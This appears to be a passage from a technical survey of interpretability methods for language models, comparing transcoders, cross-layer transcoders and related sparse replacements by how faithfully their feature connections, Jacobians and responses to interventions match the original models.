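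Shabalin and Piotrowski use this best approximation as the upper limit for any transcoder with a given number of active features. They also found that in many layers of Gemma, fewer than 10 neurons or features align with the weights of the LayerNorm that follows the MLP, and these would have determined most of the cosine similarity. They therefore compare the Jacobians before that LayerNorm's scaling.

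The rank problem disappears if the original layer is sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few neurons' vectors, so the correct decomposition is known. A transcoder reconstructed the output with 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and its directions had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity with the true vectors. This supports transcoders over SAEs, but it tests only the features' outputs, not whether the features respond to the same changes in the input as the real neurons.

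### Replacements with richer local maps

Paulo and colleagues' remedy is the *skip transcoder*, which adds a linear path from input to output:

f(x) = D·TopK(Ex + b) + Sx + b′

The matrix S can have full rank, and so can the Jacobian. But S is the same for every input, so the part of the Jacobian that varies from token to token still has to come from the few active features. The table shows how much the models' prediction loss rose when each replacement was in use:

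| Model and active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Adding the skip connection left automatic interpretability scores about the same or slightly higher. But those scores cover only the features. The skip connection also links upstream features to downstream ones, through a dense matrix S that nobody has explained. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of S to later work, and they don't report how well the replacement's derivatives match the original's.

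Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, make each active unit more powerful instead. One of their reasons is that transcoders break a computation into very small pieces. For addition, a transcoder learns a lookup table, with features for cases such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". The model may do something simpler with the geometry of its number vectors. Their replacement is

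f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × (UₜVₜx)

Each term has a gate, which is usually zero, and a matrix UₜVₜ that the gate switches on. In the best version found, these matrices had ranks from 32 to 512, with many more low ranks than high ones. One active term can therefore do what would otherwise take dozens or hundreds of features.

This is the only design in the group whose developers report a direct measure of derivative agreement. They computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the replacement and the original layer at each token, then averaged over tokens. (For the made-up weights in Olah's example, the similarity at p is 0.58.) In the 18-layer research model, mixtures of transforms scored substantially higher than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' scores also seemed to fall as their dictionaries grew. If that holds more widely, making a transcoder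 larger improves its outputs but makes its edges less trustworthy.

Comparing the two at equal numbers of active units favors the transforms, because there is much more to understand in one rank-512 transform than in one feature. Lindsey and colleagues found it about as easy to tell when a transform is active as when a feature is, but harder to tell what the transform does. They looked for the pairs of SAE features that each transform connects most strongly, but the results were hard to interpret. Labeling the edges of an attribution graph with the transforms that carry them worked better, though some labels were redundant, such as a "France" transform on an edge from "France" to "Paris".

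Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose a related design, the Mixture of Decoders. It keeps a dense hidden layer z as wide as the original MLP's, and selects a few of many decoder matrices for each token:

f(x) = Σₙ aₙ Wₙz, with Wₙ = diag(cₙ) D

The weights aₙ are nearly all zero. Each Wₙ has the same rank as the shared matrix D, provided that cₙ has no zeros, so the output isn't restricted to a few directions even when only a few decoders are active. All the decoders compute the same vector Dz, and each rescales its entries differently. Sharing D saves enough parameters for a layer to have tens of thousands of decoders.

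In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, this design preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every level of sparsity tested. When few units were active, its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders. When GPT-2 and Pythia-410M continued 512 text snippets, their output stayed identical to the original model's for longer with this design than with the other replacements. Oldfield and colleagues call the design faithful on this basis, but all these tests compare outputs on ordinary text. As the example of g(x) showed, a close match between outputs doesn't guarantee the right response to a change.

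### Perturbing both models

Jacobians compare responses to tiny changes in one layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested larger changes across many layers, using the local replacement model behind their attribution graphs. They changed the residual stream at a single token in one of three ways:

- by changing the activation of an upstream feature
- by adding the encoder direction of a feature
- by adding a random direction

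They made the same change in the original model and in the replacement. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones in each model and compared the two differences. They regard the first kind of change as the most realistic, because a random direction may do little in either model, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared length of the true change. These numbers fit a predicted change of the right length that points 37° away from the true one. Farther on, the predicted directions gradually drifted from the true ones and the predicted lengths became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Squared error depends on length as well as direction. If the predicted change is twice as long as the true one but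 still has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared error on the same scale is 1.8, which is worse than predicting no change.

Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in the original model too, so the disagreement doesn't include errors caused by holding attention patterns fixed. Replacement models with a separate transcoder for each layer had about the same cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest of these models it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

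Another test was more encouraging. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each downstream feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the total influence along all paths in the graph. A graph can thus rank effects by size fairly well even if the sizes are wrong. The measure also ignores signs, so it doesn't distinguish excitatory effects from inhibitory ones.

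Part of the agreement between the graph's predictions and the model's response is automatic. To ablate a feature, the researchers fix the outputs of the MLPs in a few layers at new values, calculated without the feature, and let the model run freely afterward. With attention frozen, a direct edge almost has to predict the effect correctly, because it only adds up fixed weights. Indirect effects are a more informative test. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, B's response to ablating A is nearly automatic, so the test is whether C also responds as predicted.

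The experiments in Ameisen and colleagues' case studies are easier to pass than the layer-by-layer comparison. The researchers usually change a group of related features, check only the direction of the effect, and intervene at the layer that gives the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

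### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can depart from the original model more easily, because a feature in one layer can write directly to the output of any later MLP. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a transcoder for each layer, the graph has a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version merges them into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other along this path, and if the original model does this too, that interaction would be missing from the cross-layer graph.

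*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates the problem in a small network with known weights. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

from four inputs that are each 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

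The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating any feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph of this replacement would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, without the two XORs in between. With separate transcoders for each layer, the second one read e, f, g and h, as the real network does.

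The real network and the cross-layer replacement respond differently to an intervention. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, both e and g are 1 and the answer is 1. If we set e to zero before the second layer runs, the real network's answer falls to 0, but the replacement's answer stays at 1 because nothing in its second layer uses e.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on each feature's activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four features that each write one such vector to a single layer sum to 4. With TopK, which limits only the number of active features, the extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

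Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. With a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders all layers contributed about equally. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because cross-layer transcoders are supposed to merge repeated features into early ones. The two types of Gemma transcoder also came from different research groups, so other differences in training may contribute.

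In the MIT software license, Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for present-tense verbs and features for words about selling combine to produce "sell". In the cross-layer graph, "sell" comes almost directly from the earliest layers, as if the model had memorized the whole phrase.

The verb features don't seem specific to the license. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table here, in which case the per-layer graph would be the misleading one.

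The toy example drew two main objections. One was that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so the researchers should find inputs, such as fractions, on which the replacement fails. The other was that a single layer can compute the same function, so it may not matter which circuit we see. The researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently, and that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original works.

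The arithmetic supports them on this point. Four features in one layer can compute

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

and the three versions with a and b swapped, c and d swapped, or both. Their sum equals the real network's answer for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. No test on inputs in that range could expose this shortcut, but setting e to zero would. For someone who only wants to predict outputs, the shortcut is harmless. It gives the wrong answer to anyone who wants to know what an intervention inside the network would do.

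The researchers' most promising remedy, which they hadn't tested, was to penalize the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. Another researcher tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and found that the active features were still spread about as unevenly across the layers, which suggests that penalizing the vectors' joined length isn't the only cause of the unevenness.

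## Do measured connections hold across prompts and across dictionaries?

Even an accurate edge describes only one token in one text. To claim that one feature drives another in general, researchers have to combine measurements from many inputs. They also have to consider whether the connection would still appear if they retrained the dictionaries.

### Averaging over inputs

Suppose the derivative between two features is +2 on one input and −2 on another. The mean is 0, as in the earlier XOR example, although the effect is strong on both inputs.

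The mean absolute value keeps the strength of the connection but loses its sign. So does the root mean square, the square root of the average squared derivative, which gives more weight to large values. One can also report the share of inputs on which the derivative exceeds a cutoff in size. The table compares these summaries for three made-up edges, with a cutoff of 1:

| Derivatives | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Share above 1 |
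|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on half the inputs, −2 on the rest | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 on every input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 4 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1% |

No single column is enough. Both kinds of mean and the root mean square rank the rare, strong connection below the weak, steady one, while the share does not detect the steady one. The values also depend on which inputs are included. Most features are active on few tokens, so the last row could describe a connection that is completely reliable whenever both features are active. Averaging over only those tokens would give 4.

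Dividing the absolute value of the mean by the mean absolute value is an easy way to check for changes of sign. The result is 0 for the first edge and 1 for the other two. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, use the same kind of ratio for whole vectors. The Jacobian lens is a method that averages the Jacobian between a middle layer and the final layer over many texts, then uses the average to translate the middle layer's vectors into words. Ostrow and colleagues argue that this average may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. For a given input direction, they divide the length of the average response by the average length of the responses, and call the result *context coherence*.

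If 100 contexts produce responses of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another, the average response has a length of only 0.1. Averaging therefore favors effects that are the same in every context over effects that depend on context. One context-dependent effect, suggested by Ostrow and colleagues, is that adding a rule such as "today is opposite day" to the text changes how the model has to process what follows.

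An average over inputs can still be useful. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the original work on the lens found a band of middle layers in a standard transformer where edits along the lens's directions strongly affected the model. But a direction with a small average effect may have a large effect on particular inputs.

### Weights that are the same on every input

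With transcoders, the direct path through the residual stream needs no averaging, because its derivative is the fixed weight eⱼ · dᵢ. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues first add up all the decoder vectors that it writes before the downstream feature reads the stream:

Vⱼᵢ = eⱼ · (sum of feature i's decoder vectors up to that point)

For example, if a feature writes (1, 0) to one layer and (0.5, 0.5) to the next, and a later feature has the encoder row (2, 1), the weight between them is (2, 1) · (1.5, 0.5) = 3.5. Activations can't be negative, so the first feature's direct contribution to the later feature's score never changes sign, and contributions from different inputs can't cancel when averaged. The weight doesn't include effects that pass through attention heads or other features.

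Reading these weights takes much less compute than building attribution graphs for a whole dataset and averaging them, so *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the weights to map connections between concepts in models that process images.

### Large weights between unrelated features

When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. They attribute this to *interference*. A dictionary has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three directions spread evenly around a plane have dot products of −0.5 with one another, even if their features never occur in the same text. A large weight between features that are never active together has no effect on the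 model's normal behavior.

To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each one by a statistic of the activations. *Expected residual attribution*, or ERA, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average contribution over all tokens, counting only those where the downstream feature is active:

ERA = Vⱼᵢ × average of (uᵢ where j is active, 0 elsewhere)

The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the downstream activation zⱼ is high, because weak activations often have unclear meanings:

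TWERA = Vⱼᵢ × (average of uᵢzⱼ) / (average of zⱼ)

Here are three made-up upstream features of a feature j that is active at 10% of tokens:

| Upstream feature | Weight into j | Its activation when j is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real input | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Inhibitor that always switches j off | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the unrelated feature, but they also remove the inhibitor, because it suppresses j so effectively that the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly.

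For the game feature, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with tiny weights also rose to the top because the two features were often active together. The ranking then mostly reflects which features occur together in the data, so a different dataset could change it. For this reason, *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that TWERA isn't reliable as a purely weight-based method.

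### Global weights for addition

Ameisen and colleagues' other solution was to look only at features that matter for one narrow task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 prompts. The same procedure left 2,931 features for the 18-layer model.

Most of the remaining weights made sense without correction. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed into lookup-table features, like the earlier one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. The lookup-table features feed into features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5". Other paths carry the approximate size of the answer. Almost no features represent the full answer until the last layers.

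The lookup-table step isn't optional. Before the activation rule, a feature's score is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second plus a constant. For any such feature,

score(1+4) + score(2+3) = score(1+3) + score(2+4)

If a feature for "the sum is 5" has positive scores on 1+4 and 2+3, at least one score on the right must also be positive, even though neither sum on the right is 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step.

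To check the pattern, the researchers intervened on one problem, 36 + 59. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the features for the sum's last digit but left those for its size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. The match may be partly luck, because the same intervention on the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

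The study shows that fixed weights can describe a mechanism that works across thousands of prompts. But the researchers chose the task first, and the map leaves out what the same features do outside that task.

### Interference in a trained model

In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference in small networks where the correct answer is known. They compared the weights of two networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and were trained from different random starting values. The weights the task requires were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so removing small weights didn't separate them.

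Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. They used a transcoder to rewrite its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They then measured how much a weight affects the model's predictions and whether removing it makes those predictions better or worse.

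In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effect is about a thousand times smaller than the effect of the token's most effective weights, because other parts of the model outweigh it.

Large weights are sometimes informative. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were among its most helpful. Small weights can mislead too. A feature for line breaks has only a small weight from the newline token, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies the signal that activates the feature, and the negative weights stop it from activating on the wrong kind of whitespace.

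Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the model's loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, by only 0.01. But many useful weights remained. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half helped the model on average. Keeping 2% of the 331 million would still leave about twice as many weights as the original transformer has parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference won't by itself give a readable map, and that finding different features is probably the better approach.

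### Training features to predict the next layer's features

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, by Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, changes the features so that each one has a few clear successors. The method, S2S, trains transcoders in two phases:

1. At each layer, a transcoder with 64 active features learns to predict the model's state at the next layer.
2. Working backward from the last layer, each transcoder continues training with 32 active features. The next layer's encoder, now fixed, turns its prediction into features, which have to match the features computed from the real state.

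The researchers describe the connections between neighboring layers with the matrix M = ED, the next layer's encoder times the current layer's decoder. Its entries are the same for every input. This formula omits J from the earlier W = E J D because the decoder already predicts the next layer's state.

Each upstream feature's score is the share of its total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest targets. A feature with ten equal connections and no others would score 0.5. Across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, S2S averaged 0.54. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.20 to 0.24, and the best alternative, a type of dictionary shared between layers, scored 0.33 to 0.39.

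These scores are surprisingly high, even for ordinary SAEs. GPT-2 Small has 768-entry vectors, and each dictionary had 12,288 features. The dot product of two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so 12,288 such magnitudes would sum to about 350. Five strong entries near 1 would then be little more than 1% of the total. Encoder rows of very unequal length could raise the score, so its absolute level is hard to interpret without knowing those lengths.

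The gain over other methods seems to come from predicting features. A control on GPT-2 Large started from the same first phase and trained for just as long, but kept predicting the next layer's vector. It scored 0.31, compared with 0.55 for S2S, and its predictions of the vector were only slightly better.

Another control shows why concentrated weights aren't enough. Kaneko and colleagues trained an unrestricted matrix to map one layer's features directly to the next layer's:

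| Method | Share of weight on five targets | Share of variance in next layer's scores predicted | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current state unchanged | – | 0.32 | 0.208 |
| Unrestricted matrix | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.185 |
| S2S | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.048 |

The third column shows how well a linear formula can predict the next layer's encoder scores from the current layer's. The unrestricted matrix had by far the most concentrated weights, but its features were no better for this prediction than leaving the state unchanged. It also preserved the model's output much less well than S2S did.

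Following the strongest connection from layer to layer gives chains of features. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. In a small test, one language model described 50 features and their strongest targets, and another judged whether the descriptions matched. They matched for 72% of the S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% of random S2S pairs.

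Finding the same concept in the next layer helps track it but explains little about how the model computes something new. Each transcoder also receives only one token's vector, so it misses information that attention brings from other tokens unless that information can be predicted from the current one. Kaneko and colleagues note that their measures of connection overlap with what S2S trains for, and treat steering and ablation as the main independent evidence. S2S gave the strongest steering in 15 of 16 comparisons at equal disturbance to the output. But steering and ablation both measure effects on the output, so they don't show that a large entry of M predicts how one feature affects another in the original model.

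### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

S2S's scores are averages over five random seeds, which set the starting values for training. Similar scores from different seeds don't mean the dictionaries contain the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if a feature in the other transcoder had similar encoder and decoder directions. In most settings, more than half of the shared features were copies of the model's own neurons, and larger dictionaries added few new shared features.

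The training method affects how much two dictionaries agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that JumpReLU SAEs are more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to letting the encoder and decoder point in different directions, and improves agreement by aligning them. Neither result is about the connections between features.

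Li tested the connections themselves, using TopK SAEs at two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M. He trained six pairs from different seeds, and two more that had the same starting values but saw the training data in a different order. Since dictionaries A and B describe the same model, they have the same block Jacobian J. Suppose each decoder direction in A is a combination of a few directions in B, so that D_A = D_B M, and each encoder row in A is likewise a combination of B's rows, so that E_A = N E_B. (M here is a translation between dictionaries, not the S2S matrix.) Putting both into the formula W = E J D shows that A's Jacobian is B's with a translation on each side:

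W_A = N W_B M

For example, suppose an upstream feature in dictionary A has the direction 0.8 d₁ + 0.6 d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are two feature directions in dictionary B. If the downstream feature is the same in both dictionaries and its derivatives along d₁ and d₂ are 3 and 1, its derivative along the direction in A is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The same response therefore appears as one connection in A and two in B.

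Real translations are only approximate. Li scores them by the share of the squared size of A's graph that they recover, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than an empty graph:

| Part of A's graph to recover | What the translation uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | One B feature for each A feature | 0.22 |
| All features | Combinations of B features | 0.57 |
| A's active features | Combinations of all B features | 0.85 |
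| A's active features | Combinations of B's active features only | 0.47 |

Matching features one to one makes the graphs look much more different than they are. A single direction from B could fit only 20% of A's decoder directions.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from features that are active in one dictionary while their counterparts in the other are not. In the example, if d₂'s feature is inactive in B at this token, a graph of active features leaves out its contribution, and the translated derivative falls from 3 to 2.4. The drop was almost as large (0.34 compared with 0.38) between the two pairs with the same starting values, so even the order of the training data matters.

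Li finds that most of the missing part belongs to features whose scores are just below the TopK cutoff. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. But each dictionary has 16,384 features, so a tenth is about 1,600, which is 50 times the 32 that are normally active. Adding that many loses the short list of features that made the graph readable.

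Even the score of 0.85 allows substantial error. It uses squared sizes, so the remaining 15% corresponds to an error about 39% as large as the graph itself. The skip connection may also account for much of the agreement, so the score doesn't show how well the connections that attention and the MLP create would transfer.

### Reading an edge as a fact about the model

The derivative eⱼ · (J dᵢ) measures how the model responds along eⱼ to a small change along dᵢ. This measurement remains valid even if another dictionary lacks those directions. But the claim that feature i is one of five inputs to feature j depends on how the dictionary divides up the model's state, as do Jacobian sparsity and any other count of connections.

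An edge missing from a second dictionary may have split into several edges, or its features may have fallen just below the activation cutoff. To distinguish these cases from real disagreement, a researcher can write the first dictionary's feature directions as combinations of the second's and include inactive features in the comparison. Changing the model's activations along the original feature direction also tests the effect without relying on which features are active in the second dictionary.

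Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that a connection is meaningful either. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, interference varied because the networks differed. But two dictionaries for the same model can both contain an interference weight, because it comes from how that model packs its features. Stable features also aren't necessarily new discoveries, since many in Gemma's transcoders copy neurons. Checking for stability can still expose features that only look meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, few features recurred across seeds when the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a case that automatic interpretability scores can miss.
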